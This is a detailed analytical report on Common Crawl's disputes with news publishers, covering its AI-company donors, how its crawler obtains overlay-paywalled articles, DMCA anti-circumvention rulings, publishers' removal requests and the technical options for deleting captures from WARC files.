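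This leaves a gap in NMA's case. In its April 2026 letter, NMA says that AI developers "are in fact using" Common Crawl's content in commercial products. It cites the 2020 GPT-3 paper and a 2022 Google paper on LaMDA, which used C4 and powered the early version of the Bard chatbot. Both papers are good evidence of past use. The case for current use is strong for open models, whose developers publish their sources, but it rests mostly on inference for closed ones. Common Crawl lent support to that inference in 2026 by telling marketers that its crawl trains AI systems.

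### Who pays for Common Crawl

NMA claims that AI-linked donors and data brokers gave more than 60% of Common Crawl's 2024 donations. This seems to conflict with Common Crawl's own account. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) called donations from AI companies and other recent supporters "a small fraction of our overall operating needs".

Common Crawl has to name its larger donors in its annual tax return, Form 990-PF. The 2023 figures below come from Common Crawl's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, and the 2024 figures come from Siviq, a website that republishes data from nonprofits' returns.

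| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Elbaz Family Foundation | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Anthropic | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| OpenAI | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Schmidt Foundation | none listed | $250,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $100,000 | none listed |
| Stanford University donor-advised fund | $100,000 | none listed |
| DuckDuckGo | $50,000 | none listed |
| Microsoft and Hugging Face | none listed | $45,000 |
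| Other named donors | $37,500 | $162,500 |
| **All gifts** | **$1,297,751** | **$1,467,543** |
| **All spending** | **$600,149** | **$1,326,638** |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which all develop AI models, gave $545,000 in 2024, or 37% of the gifts. NMA's figure of more than 60% depends on a wider definition of "AI-linked". Adding the Schmidt Foundation brings the share to 54%. NMA says "the Google founder" sponsors the foundation, presumably meaning Eric Schmidt, who was Google's chief executive and not a founder. The return gives only the foundation's name and a San Francisco address. Three smaller technology donors (Constellation Network, Skye Global AI and Anaconda) bring the share to 59%. NMA presumably counted at least one more donor to get past 60%, but its figure is about right under the wider definition.

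NMA also says 2023 was "similar", which is an exaggeration. Anthropic and OpenAI gave 39% of that year's gifts. Adding Andreessen Horowitz and the Allen Institute for AI, which gave $25,000, raises the share to only 48%.

Skrenta's claim is less accurate, because neither year's gifts were a small fraction of spending. The four AI developers' gifts equalled 41% of Common Crawl's spending in 2024, and gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI alone equalled 83% in 2023.

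He may have been counting costs that don't appear in the spending total. Common Crawl reported only $68,728 for web hosting in 2024, because Amazon sponsors the archive's storage. At Amazon's list price of roughly two cents per gigabyte per month, storing 10 PiB would cost about $2.6 million a year, excluding downloads. If Common Crawl's "operating needs" include that sum, the four developers covered about 14% of them, which could reasonably be called "a small fraction". But Amazon also develops AI models. If its free storage counts toward Common Crawl's needs, Amazon should count as a supporter too, and AI companies would then have provided most of the total.

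Both statements can be true only because they measure different things. NMA measures a broad group of donors' share of cash gifts, while Skrenta's statement holds if he measured a narrow group's share of cash and donated services combined. A reader who wants one number could reasonably use 37%, the share of 2024 cash gifts that came from companies developing AI models.

Skrenta was right that the Elbaz foundation had earlier paid for almost everything. Common Crawl received $451,418 in gifts in 2022, according to Intellispect's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, and Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation* shows that the Elbaz Family Foundation gave $450,000 of that. That changed in 2023. The foundation remained the largest single donor that year and the next, but it supplied only about a third of the money in 2024.

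Common Crawl used the new money to grow and to build up savings. Its spending more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, when it had a full-time executive director and a full-time chief technology officer, each with a salary of more than $170,000. It ended 2024 with $1.47 million in cash, more than it had spent all year, so it could have kept crawling for a while after losing its AI donors.

### Common Crawl's relationship with AI developers

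AI developers are also important to Common Crawl as users. Its crawl engineer told Baack in 2023 that people working on language models outnumbered all its other users. That August, Common Crawl redesigned its home page to feature language models prominently; the old version hadn't mentioned them. Developers had also asked for pages in more languages, and the engineer already wanted to improve language coverage.

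NMA implies money explains Common Crawl's attitude to publishers. Skrenta says no donor has any control over what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes, and nothing in the tax returns contradicts him. Common Crawl's dislike of removing material is also much older than the donations. In 2011, when Elbaz was paying for nearly everything, Common Crawl argued in a blog post that even spam might belong in the archive, because people building spam filters would need examples. Its director applied the same reasoning to AI in 2023, telling Baack that "ripping pages out of the internet" was the wrong way to change what a language model does, and that any restriction should apply when people use the data, not when Common Crawl collects it.

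## Did Common Crawl take articles from behind paywalls?

DCN's letter mentions "paywalled" and "subscriber-only" articles. Common Crawl says it doesn't collect these, but Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic in November 2025 that it had collected a great many. He estimated that the archive contains millions of articles from news organisations around the world, including The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and The Atlantic itself. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*, a blog post about the investigation, praises him for checking Common Crawl's claims against the archive.

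Skrenta replied the same day that Common Crawl does not go "behind paywalls", log in to websites or use any "method designed to evade access restrictions". Reisner had written that its crawler, CCBot, is "immune to some of the paywall mechanisms used by news publishers", not that it logs in. The two men largely agree about what CCBot does but disagree about whether that amounts to going behind a paywall.

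### Two kinds of paywall

Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* distinguishes two main kinds of paywall. With an overlay paywall, the server sends every visitor the whole article, along with code that runs in the visitor's browser and hides the text if the visitor doesn't subscribe. With a server-side paywall, the server checks for a subscription first and sends only a preview, such as the headline and opening paragraph, until the reader logs in.

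CCBot requests pages in the same way whichever kind of paywall a site uses. If the paywall is an overlay, the HTML that CCBot saves contains the full article, and CCBot never runs the code that would hide it. CCBot gets only the preview from a site with a server-side paywall, because it has no account.

Most of Skrenta's denial is therefore compatible with Reisner's findings. Outsiders can check the part about logins, because a login would normally show up in the stored request as a cookie or another credential. Reisner describes a crawler that never runs the paywall's code. PPC Land's statement that the crawler "circumvents" paywalls makes it sound as if CCBot does something special on news sites.

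Skrenta also makes a broader claim in the post that is much harder to defend: "We do not scrape paywalled material." This is true only if "paywalled" means that the server withholds the article. A reader who sees an overlay would also call the article paywalled, and so would the publisher that charges for it.

### Why publishers send the full text

Publishers had good commercial reasons to use overlays. One, as Pixel Envy points out, is that overlays let search engines' crawlers read the full text. If a newspaper mentions a small company in the twelfth paragraph of an article, someone who searches for that company can find the article and perhaps subscribe. A search engine that could read only the opening paragraph would have much less text to match to searches.

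Overlays also suit newspapers that let each visitor read a few free articles a month. The server can send everyone the same page while code in the browser counts the articles each visitor opens. A server-side paywall can offer the same allowance, but the server then has to track visitors who have no account.

Pixel Envy argues that publishers could have built harder paywalls, but also that AI has turned reasonable trade-offs into "fully opened backdoors". Both points seem right. A newspaper lost very little when a few readers got around an overlay. Once CCBot had saved the page, anyone could download it from a public archive years later, even if the newspaper had since moved to a server-side paywall.

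Publishers could also have kept their overlays and barred only CCBot through robots.txt, which would not have affected search engines. Many have since done so, but they probably saw little reason to before they knew that AI developers used the archive.

### What counts as circumvention

The difference between the two paywalls could decide a claim under section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress compared this to breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a book, according to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*, a 2026 legal overview. The claim is separate from copyright infringement. Tobitt's account of DCN's letter doesn't mention a section 1201 claim, but the newspapers suing Brave allege that it got around paywalls.

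A publisher would have to prove that its paywall controls access to its work and that Common Crawl circumvented the paywall. A paywall controls access if, in ordinary operation, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment" before anyone can reach the work. The copyright owner must also have authorised the measure. The statute's definition of circumvention includes avoiding or bypassing a measure as well as decrypting a work.

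A server-side paywall should easily meet the definition of an access control, because the reader has to supply a password to get the text. But CCBot doesn't get past such paywalls, so there is nothing to sue over. CCBot does obtain text covered by an overlay, but a court might decide that the overlay never controlled access to it.

No US court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on whether a news paywall is an access control. The closest rulings concern robots.txt, systems that block bots, and YouTube's protections against downloading. All six cases below were at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so a claim that survives may still fail later.

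| Case | Federal court | Date | Measure | Section 1201 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis v. OpenAI | Southern District of New York | 15 and 18 December 2025 | Robots.txt | Dismissed |
| Cordova v. Huneault | Northern District of California | 23 January 2026 | YouTube's download protection | Survived |
| Sony v. Uncharted Labs (Udio) | Southern District of New York | 15 April 2026 | YouTube's download protection | Survived |
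| Google v. SerpApi | Northern District of California | July 2026 | Google's bot-blocking system | Dismissed, partly with leave to amend |
| Reddit v. SerpApi | Southern District of New York | July 2026 | Google's bot-blocking system | Mostly survived |
| Lawsuit against Runway AI | A federal court in New York | About November 2026 | YouTube's download protection | Survived |

### Robots.txt as a sign on the grass

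Ziff Davis, one of the publishers in NMA's Exhibit A, accused OpenAI of ignoring the robots.txt files on its websites. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim, comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. He also reasoned that ignoring an instruction isn't circumvention (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*).

Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default and that OpenAI had deliberately reconfigured its crawler to stop obeying it. Three days after the first ruling, Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, rejected the amendment. He reasoned that a robots.txt file stops a crawler only if the crawler's maker has chosen to obey it.

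On this reasoning, Common Crawl would not violate section 1201 even if CCBot ignored a newspaper's robots.txt. The ruling also supports Common Crawl's position on overlays, since a crawler can receive the article without taking any extra step. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an overlay stops most people who open the page in an ordinary browser, while a robots.txt file doesn't stop a crawler that ignores it.

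### Barriers that stop bots but not people

SerpApi sells a tool that collects Google's search results automatically. Google tries to prevent this with SearchGuard, a system that tests visitors' browsers and sometimes gives them a puzzle to solve. Google and Reddit each sued SerpApi for getting past SearchGuard.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's claims for two reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. The law doesn't protect search results that contain no copyrighted material, so she dismissed the claims about those results permanently. For the rest, Google hadn't shown that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard. She gave Google 21 days to fix this, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed* (2026). Google filed a new complaint, and SerpApi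 (2026) asked the court in August to dismiss that one too. There was no known decision by early December. A newspaper should be able to prove authorisation more easily than Google, since it usually owns its articles and chooses its own paywall.

Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's claims proceed, MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on 31 July. Reddit had described its licensing agreement with Google in more detail, including Google's duty to protect Reddit's content. The defendants argued that SearchGuard can't control access to content that any person can read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Engelmayer disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a home's door for residents but not for visitors.

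This ruling would help a newspaper that used a similar system to keep bots away from its articles, even its free ones. It is less useful to a newspaper with an overlay paywall, because a crawler that never runs the overlay's code gets the whole article, while SearchGuard withholds search results from crawlers that fail its tests. Reddit also accused SerpApi of disguising its requests with proxies and false browser names, whereas CCBot identifies itself.

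Engelmayer's ruling could also allow more parties to sue. He held that someone who doesn't own the copyright can sue under section 1201 if the circumvention injured them in a way the law was meant to prevent. A trade body like DCN would still have to show an injury that gave it the right to sue.

### Lessons from YouTube

The YouTube cases are closer to the overlay problem, because YouTube sends the video to anyone who wants to watch it. The plaintiffs say its "rolling cipher" is meant to stop people from saving the file. In *Cordova*, the judge held that the public's free access to the videos didn't defeat the claim. McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”*, objects that rulings like this let the DMCA take over copyright law for public content.

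Section 1201(a) prohibits circumventing controls on access, not controls on copying, and Udio, an AI music company, argued that YouTube's system only prevents copying. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that Judge Alvin Hellerstein let Sony's claim go ahead anyway. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports that another New York judge has since refused to dismiss a similar lawsuit over AI training.

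Publishers could use these rulings to argue that sending someone a file doesn't always give them access to it in every form. They could say that an ordinary browser runs the overlay's code, so a reader has to log in during ordinary operation. Common Crawl could answer that a downloader has to deal with YouTube's cipher to get the file, while CCBot has nothing to solve or decode.

Older appeals court decisions also favour Common Crawl. In *Lexmark* (2004), the Sixth Circuit found no effective access control where a company had blocked one way of reaching its software but left another open, like a house with a locked front door and an open back door. The Ninth Circuit adopted the comparison in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically. According to Chambers, the court found that Blizzard's anti-cheat system controlled access to parts of the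 game on Blizzard's server, but not to parts that the software could reach without going through that system. An article that arrives in full before the overlay runs looks more like the parts that the system did not control.

The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in New York, may soon rule on an appeal by Yout, a service that saves YouTube videos as files. In 2022 a Connecticut judge ruled against Yout, partly because YouTube has no download button and a user has to change a value in a web request to get the whole file. Yout says there is no barrier because anyone with a browser can watch the videos, while the RIAA, the record industry's trade body, replies that the right to watch a stream isn't a right to download it (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube’s Alleged Copyright Barriers*).

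A victory for the RIAA would strengthen publishers' argument that CCBot obtained their articles in a way they never offered. If Yout won, Common Crawl could more easily argue that text sent to everyone has no access control. But in a November filing, Yout (2025) contrasted YouTube's videos with content behind a paywall, without distinguishing overlays from server-side paywalls.

Common Crawl currently has the better argument on overlays, because CCBot requests pages under its own name and keeps what the server sends. Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026) makes an objection that doesn't depend on how a barrier works. The group hopes courts will refuse to let copyright law restrict scraping for fair use at all. Publishers would reply that this leaves them with the burden of stopping every crawler themselves.

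### How many subscriber articles the archive holds

If a publisher won, the damages could depend heavily on the number of articles, because the DMCA lets a court award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court treated a million captures as a million acts, the minimum would be $200 million, more than a hundred times Common Crawl's cash at the end of 2024.

Reisner's estimate of millions isn't precise enough for that calculation. It counts articles from news organisations, and some may have been free when CCBot fetched them. The New York Times, for example, introduced its metered paywall in 2011, three years after Common Crawl began collecting pages. The Times's own count of its records in the archive has the same problem, and could also include pages that aren't articles or captures that hold only a preview.

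Researchers could get a better figure by taking a random sample of Common Crawl's captures of a newspaper's website, checking which ones contain a complete article, and looking for paywall code in the same HTML. Google also asks publishers to label paywalled text in their HTML, so many recent captures should show whether the article was for subscribers. No such count seems to have been published, although anyone could do one without Common Crawl's help.

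## Did Common Crawl remove articles when publishers asked?

Since 2023, publishers have been asking Common Crawl to delete its existing copies of their articles, paywalled or not. Common Crawl seems to have stopped crawling at least some of these publishers' sites, and it has hidden many of their pages from its public search tool. But it probably had not deleted the copies by November 2025, when Reisner published his investigation in The Atlantic, although it had by then told several publishers that removal was at least half done.

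### The New York Times

The New York Times sent Common Crawl a notice in July 2023 asking it to remove the Times content it had already copied. By November, Times spokesperson Charlie Stadtlander had told Business Insider that the newspaper was "pleased that Common Crawl complied", according to PPC Land's summary of the Atlantic investigation.

Others took the Times's request as a success. Baack's 2024 study for the Mozilla Foundation mentions that the Times had pushed Common Crawl to remove its content, and a Danish group that made a similar request that year cited the Times as the only precedent.

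In its complaint against OpenAI, filed a month later, the Times counted at least 16 million Times records in the archive, which seems inconsistent with Stadtlander's statement. But its lawyers may have made that count before Common Crawl acted on the notice, so the figure doesn't prove that the articles were still there in December 2023.

Reisner later found many Times articles in the archive and told Stadtlander, the newspaper's spokesperson. Stadtlander then said the Times understood from Common Crawl that the nonprofit had "deleted the majority of the Times's content" and was still working on the rest. Two years earlier, the Times had described the request as met. Common Crawl's messages to the newspaper are not public, so it isn't clear whether Common Crawl overstated what it had done in 2023 or the Times read too much into what it was told.

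### The Danish Rights Alliance

The Danish case is better documented. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, wrote to Common Crawl in July 2024. Thomas Heldrup, the alliance's head of content protection, later showed Reisner a redacted copy of the emails.

Rights Alliance announced on 2 September 2024 that Common Crawl had stopped copying articles from the websites of several Danish media companies (*Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses’ content*). For the articles it already held, Common Crawl had promised only to review its datasets "in order to remove content" belonging to those companies.

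In December 2024, about five months after the first request, Common Crawl's attorney confirmed that it had started removing the members' content "from the data archive" and said that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed." Other publishers received similar messages. After several follow-up emails, Common Crawl told some of them that removal was 50% complete, then 70%, then 80%. Skrenta didn't answer when Reisner asked where these figures came from.

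The attorney's statement is the most damaging one known because it is specific and in writing. It also refers to the archive itself, so a publisher would naturally conclude that half of its articles had been removed from the stored files.

The figures may have an innocent explanation. Common Crawl publishes a separate index for each crawl, and by 2024 it had roughly a hundred crawls. Staff may have been hiding a publisher's pages in one index at a time and reporting the percentage of crawls they had finished, which would have risen steadily, as the figures in the emails did. This is a guess, since Common Crawl has never explained the figures. Even if it is correct, "removed" was a misleading word for pages that anyone could still download.

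### French publishers

On 1 September 2025, SEPM (2025), the French magazine publishers' union, announced that it and the Alliance, a body for general news publishers, were sending coordinated formal notices. They wanted their members' content removed from Common Crawl's archive and from two datasets derived from it, C4 and Oscar. The two bodies say their members employ 57% of French journalists.

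They said they planned to document how much press content the datasets held, have it removed so that publishers could negotiate from a stronger position, and gather evidence for legal action against companies that had profited from it. They also asked for removal from C4 and Oscar, which are separate from the archive. SEPM made its announcement as the campaign began, and neither body appears to have announced a result since.

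### What "removed" meant in the Netherlands

BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy organisation, seemed to have achieved much more. On 4 November 2025 it announced that Common Crawl had met its request, made on behalf of several Dutch news publishers, to remove more than two million Dutch news articles.

The press generally reported this as deletion. The Dutch business news programme RTL Z ran the headline *Twee miljoen Nederlandse nieuwsberichten verwijderd uit AI-database* ("Two million Dutch news reports removed from AI database"; van Dijke, 2025). Creative Industries News also treated the removal as finished in *Common Crawl removes over two million news articles from its database*, while Piracy Monitor wrote in *Netherlands* that Common Crawl "is removing" the articles.

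BREIN later used a different word, writing in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that Common Crawl made the two million articles "inaccessible" after receiving a formal notice. In the same passage, BREIN writes that it took two Dutch language models and a training dataset "offline", so it may have chosen the weaker word for Common Crawl on purpose.

Skrenta also used the word "inaccessible" in his reply to The Atlantic, on the same day as BREIN's announcement. He explained that when a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl makes the pages "inaccessible through our public tools and indices" and does not edit the files. In the Dutch case, Common Crawl therefore most likely hid two million index entries and left the captures in the WARC files. Nobody seems to have published a check of the Dutch articles.

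According to Piracy Monitor, BREIN wanted to stop AI services from training models on the articles. Hiding an index entry makes an article harder to look up, but developers who build datasets like FineWeb process whole crawls, so they would still get any Dutch article hidden only in the index.

BREIN also reports that Common Crawl said it would "henceforth" respect the restrictions in robots.txt. This is odd, because Skrenta listed obeying robots.txt among principles that "have not changed in over a decade". BREIN may mean that Common Crawl promised to follow rules the Dutch publishers had recently added. It gives no evidence that CCBot had ignored existing rules.

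### What The Atlantic found in the files

Reisner found large numbers of articles in the archive from the Times, members of the Danish Rights Alliance and other publishers that had asked for removal. This alone doesn't disprove the claim that Common Crawl had deleted most of the Times's content. The Times had counted at least 16 million records, so deleting 90% of them would still have left at least 1.6 million.

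Skrenta doesn't dispute that the articles were in the archive. He wrote that WARC is an "immutable format" used by libraries and archivists, and that Common Crawl can't edit published files "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it filters a publisher's pages out of later crawls and keeps its tools from showing the old ones. Whether the files can be edited is a separate technical question, but his answer effectively concedes Reisner's point, because what he calls "a removal process" leaves the old captures in place.

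The file dates are stronger evidence that Common Crawl had removed nothing. Its storage system records when each file was last modified, and Reisner found no content file that appeared to have been modified since 2016. Common Crawl has added many files since then, so the finding presumably means that it had not changed any file after releasing it. To remove an article from a WARC file, Common Crawl would have to replace the file with a new version, which would have a new date. All the requests described here date from 2023 or later.

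The dates would not show whether Common Crawl had deleted an entire file. But deleting a whole file would also have destroyed thousands of captures from unrelated sites, and Common Crawl has never said that it did this. If the dates are right, the share of Danish content removed from the files by December 2024 was close to zero, not 50%.

Skrenta's reply doesn't mention the file dates, though he writes that "every update is logged and timestamped". If Common Crawl had deleted half of the Danish articles, it should have a record of the changed files and could have published it.

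### The search tool that found nothing

Reisner also tested the search tool on Common Crawl's website, which PPC Land describes as the only nontechnical way to see what the archive holds. A visitor picks a crawl and enters a web address, and the tool lists the captures. For nytimes.com, it returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 through 2022, although most of those crawls contain Times articles.

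The tool returned the same false result for more than 1,000 other domains across several crawls. Most belonged to publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, the Financial Times, The Washington Post, Wired and The Atlantic itself. The companies behind these publications had all sent Common Crawl legal requests. At least one publisher told Reisner that it had used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone.

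One of Skrenta's two answers to this was that Common Crawl designed its search tools "for efficient search, not for legal confirmation of every URL's removal status". That is a reasonable general warning, and a publisher's lawyers would be unwise to rely on a search box. But Skrenta doesn't say that Common Crawl gave publishers this warning before The Atlantic published its findings, and someone who had just received an email about removal had good reason to trust the tool's results.

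His other answer was that a "no captures" result "reflects how indices are generated, not what is stored internally", which suggests a technical side effect. But he had written a few paragraphs earlier that Common Crawl deliberately makes these pages inaccessible through its indices, which he called "standard practice in large-scale web archiving". The earlier explanation fits the evidence better, because an accident would not affect mainly the publishers that had sent legal requests.

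Hiding pages at their owner's request is defensible, since it makes them harder to find and the owner might prefer that to nothing. But the message "No captures" is false when the captures exist. Common Crawl could have displayed a notice that it had hidden the site's pages at the owner's request, which would also have shown publishers that the pages were still stored.

### Explanations that don't fit together

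Common Crawl has given several reasons why old articles remain. Skrenta first told Reisner that removal requests were "a pain in the ass" but that Common Crawl complied with them. In a second conversation he said it was "making an earnest effort", then added that the file format was meant to be immutable: "You can't delete anything from it." In his written reply he cited the format again and said the archive's size makes "real-time deletion technically complex". Some publishers were told that the obstacle was cost, according to the DCN letter that Tobitt saw.

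Size and cost could explain why deletion is slow, but if the files are immutable, deletion is impossible. In that case, Common Crawl's percentages, including the 80% figure, were wrong or referred to something other than deletion. If the files can be edited, Common Crawl still hadn't edited them to remove the articles by November 2025, whatever it had told publishers.

Skrenta's best defence is that "no one at Common Crawl has ever claimed this work was instantaneous or complete". The emails Reisner described are consistent with this because they gave partial figures, though those figures could still be false. But BREIN says Common Crawl confirmed that it "has complied" with the Dutch request, which sounds a lot like a claim of completion.

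It is harder to show that Common Crawl lied than that it misled publishers, because lying requires knowing the truth, and none of the published emails shows what the attorney or the staff knew. If staff used "removed" as shorthand for "hidden in the index", the attorney may have passed on their number in good faith, using a word the publishers understood differently. DCN's lawyers think such assurances may be legal misrepresentation, but the publishers were misled whether or not a court would agree.

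Skrenta ended his reply by inviting The Atlantic to "inspect our datasets", which Reisner had already done. Common Crawl's public statements since then don't suggest that it has begun deleting anything. The News/Media Alliance complained in its April 2026 letter that Common Crawl had neither removed the old content nor confirmed that it would do so soon, "if at all". In the group's press release about the letter, Coffey accused Common Crawl of "failing to honor our opt outs to remove content already taken". No post title on Common Crawl's blog up to November 2026 announces a deletion from the archive. Common Crawl could have changed old files without blogging about it, but the change would appear in the file dates.

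### The opt-out registry

Until September 2025, the archive's users had no easy way to find out which publishers had sent legal requests. In spring 2025, Nayak (2025) asked on Common Crawl's public forum, in *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl*, how to find out which sites it leaves out. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl replied that users "don't directly see" publishers who send legal letters. Those letters left no public record, though another member pointed out that the saved robots.txt files, which go back to 2016, show how a site's rules changed.

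Common Crawl published the opt-out registry on 17 September 2025, describing it as the full list "for every legal request we have received". The registry shows who made each request and which websites it covers. According to Tobitt, by June 2026 it included the BBC, The Guardian, the Financial Times, Reuters, the Associated Press and Le Monde, alongside the large entry from NMA. The News/Media Alliance also names The Atlantic, The Economist, the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Toronto Star among the publishers that had sent requests of their own. Because the registry covers legal requests, a newspaper that only blocks CCBot in its robots.txt file would not appear there.

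The announcement doesn't include a notice to avoid the listed sites' content, although NMA wrote that Common Crawl "maintains" that it gives such notice. The announcement also doesn't mention captures already in the archive. A developer could assume from it that Common Crawl had removed the listed sites' pages, although Reisner's findings suggest that the older ones are still there. To respect the publishers' wishes, the developer would have to find the registry, match its domains against the captures in each crawl and discard the matches.

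The registry gave outsiders a way to check Common Crawl's behaviour. Reisner relied partly on Common Crawl's disclosures, presumably including the registry, to show that the companies behind the major publications missing from the search tool had sent Common Crawl legal requests. Without a public list, he would have had to ask each publisher.

Common Crawl has promoted the registry modestly. Its page about CCBot directs website owners to the blog announcement. Common Crawl's *October/November 2025 Newsletter* (2025), published on 3 November, the day before the Atlantic article, included a short item on the registry, which identifies publishers that had refused to be in AI training data. The item appeared directly below one promoting a blog post on "Why Your Content Needs to Exist in AI Training Data".

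In April 2026, one copy of Common Crawl's registry announcement carried the note "this post has been marked as obsolete". This was probably a website fault rather than a sign that Common Crawl had withdrawn or replaced the registry. The same copy had a correction, unrelated to publishers, about possible duplicate entries in datasets of links between websites that Common Crawl released before a 2022 fix. A copy of the newsletter carried the same "obsolete" note in December 2025, when the newsletter was only weeks old. Both copies came from an alternative address for the blog, and copies at the main address had no such note. In August 2026, the newsletter at the main address still directed readers to the registry announcement.

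The registry was still online in June 2026, two months after the "obsolete" note appeared, and had grown by hundreds of websites. Common Crawl has not announced a replacement. The "Opt-Out Ledger" in its website menu is the same registry under a new name.

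## Can articles be deleted from the archive?

Common Crawl could delete individual articles from its archive, and the computing would probably cost thousands of dollars rather than millions. Skrenta most often cites the obstacle that WARC files are "immutable", a claim about the file format that is easy to check against its specification.

### How a WARC file is built

The International Internet Preservation Consortium (IIPC), a group of national libraries and other web archives, wrote the file format that Common Crawl uses. According to IIPC's *The WARC Format 1.0*, each record in a file has a header, which gives details such as the date and content length, followed by the content.

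IIPC recommends compressing every record separately. A program can then use the index to find where a record starts and unpack it without touching the rest of the file. Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* gives the example of an October 2025 capture of the organisation's Get Started page. The index entry names the WARC file and gives an offset of 160,581,106 bytes and a length of 12,695 bytes. To retrieve the record, a program requests bytes 160,581,106 to 160,593,800 of that file, which unpack to about 66,000 bytes of content.

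The WARC specification has no rule against changing a file, and a file remains valid after a record is removed. The format's checksums each cover a single record, so those of the remaining records stay correct. Only someone who had saved a checksum of the whole file would find a mismatch.

Common Crawl already makes new WARC files out of old ones. In November 2026, it offered a sample file for its warc2zip tool, with 500 captures from one of that summer's crawls. To delete a newspaper's articles, Common Crawl would do something similar on a much larger scale, copying every record except the newspaper's.

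Archivists do have a reason not to alter their files. *WARC Implementation Guidelines 1.0* (Oury, 2009) gives advice from a group that included staff of the French national library, the Library of Congress and the Internet Archive. It advises against deleting a capture that contains a virus, unless an institution's security policy strictly forbids it to hold viruses, because deletion "goes against the goal of maintaining the collection's integrity and authenticity". It also warns that changing one record means re-indexing the whole file.

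Skrenta is therefore right that deletion damages the archive's integrity, in the sense that the archive would no longer show everything CCBot collected. This is a reason not to delete articles, but archivists accept exceptions to it. The files are immutable because Common Crawl has chosen not to change them.

### Four ways to remove a capture

The article's text is in the WARC file's response record, with the capture's request and metadata records on either side. The index gives only the position of the response, so a program would have to find the other two records next to it. A full deletion also has to cover the matching WET file, which has another copy of the text, and the WAT file, which has the page's links.

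**Deleting the index entry** takes the least work, and Common Crawl appears to have used this method for many publishers. The index is sorted by web address, domain first, and compressed in blocks of 3,000 lines, so 200,000 entries from one newspaper would fill only about 67 neighbouring blocks. But the article stays in the WARC file, where it can be read without the index. A September 2026 guide by Common Crawl includes a few lines of code that open a WARC file and print the address of each page in it. Anyone who saved the old index could also still use it to find and download the article.

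Common Crawl could **rewrite the file without the capture**. It would have to upload a new version, because Amazon's storage service doesn't let users cut bytes out of the middle of a stored file. If the capture's three records took up 14,000 bytes, every later record would start 14,000 bytes earlier. Common Crawl could correct its own index, but not the lists of offsets that users have saved, such as those its warc2zip tool creates so that users can fetch the same captures again. An old offset would usually point to the middle of another record, and the download wouldn't unpack.

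Common Crawl could avoid that problem by **replacing the capture with filler** of exactly the same length. The compression format, gzip, can store data without compressing it, so a programmer can pad the filler to the exact byte. The archive format's specification requires software to skip record types it doesn't recognise, so Common Crawl could define a "removed" type that gives the date and reason. Some tools may not follow that rule, so Common Crawl would need to test the common ones first. It would still have to upload a new version of the file, but all other offsets would stay valid. For people who use the archive, this is probably the best of the four methods.

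**Withdrawing the whole file** takes almost no work, but nearly all of the 22,000 or so captures lost with each file would be from websites whose owners hadn't requested any removals.

### One publisher in 86,000 files

Suppose a crawl has 200,000 captures from one publisher, spread at random over 100,000 WARC files. With an average of two captures per file, the probability that a given file has none is e⁻², or about 13.5%. Common Crawl would therefore have to replace about 86,500 files to remove less than 0.01% of the crawl's pages.

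| Method | Files affected | Effect on other websites' captures | Publisher's text left in the crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete index entries | A few index files | None | All of it |
| Rewrite without the captures | About 86,500 WARC files and their WAT and WET files | Roughly a billion move to new offsets | None |
| Replace with filler | The same files | None | None |
| Withdraw whole files | The same files | About 1.9 billion lost | None |

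The assumptions are realistic. Common Crawl lists exactly 100,000 WARC files for November 2026. It also publishes capture counts for the 500 domains with the most pages. In the December 2025 crawl, Voice of America had 247,673 captures, El País 180,692 and CBS News 151,407. With as many captures as CBS News, a publisher would have at least one in 78% of 100,000 files. Fandom, which NMA listed in its Exhibit A, had 1.45 million captures, enough to appear in practically every file. The New York Times's count of at least 16 million records is also consistent with these figures, averaging about 160,000 per crawl over roughly a hundred crawls.

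Common Crawl spreads captures only partly at random. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer there, described the process in a reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. Common Crawl divides each crawl into 100 segments and keeps groups of up to 100 to 200 URLs from the same host in one segment, to avoid repeatedly looking up the host and its robots.txt file. After fetching a segment, it uses a hash of each URL to shuffle the captures across that segment's WARC files.

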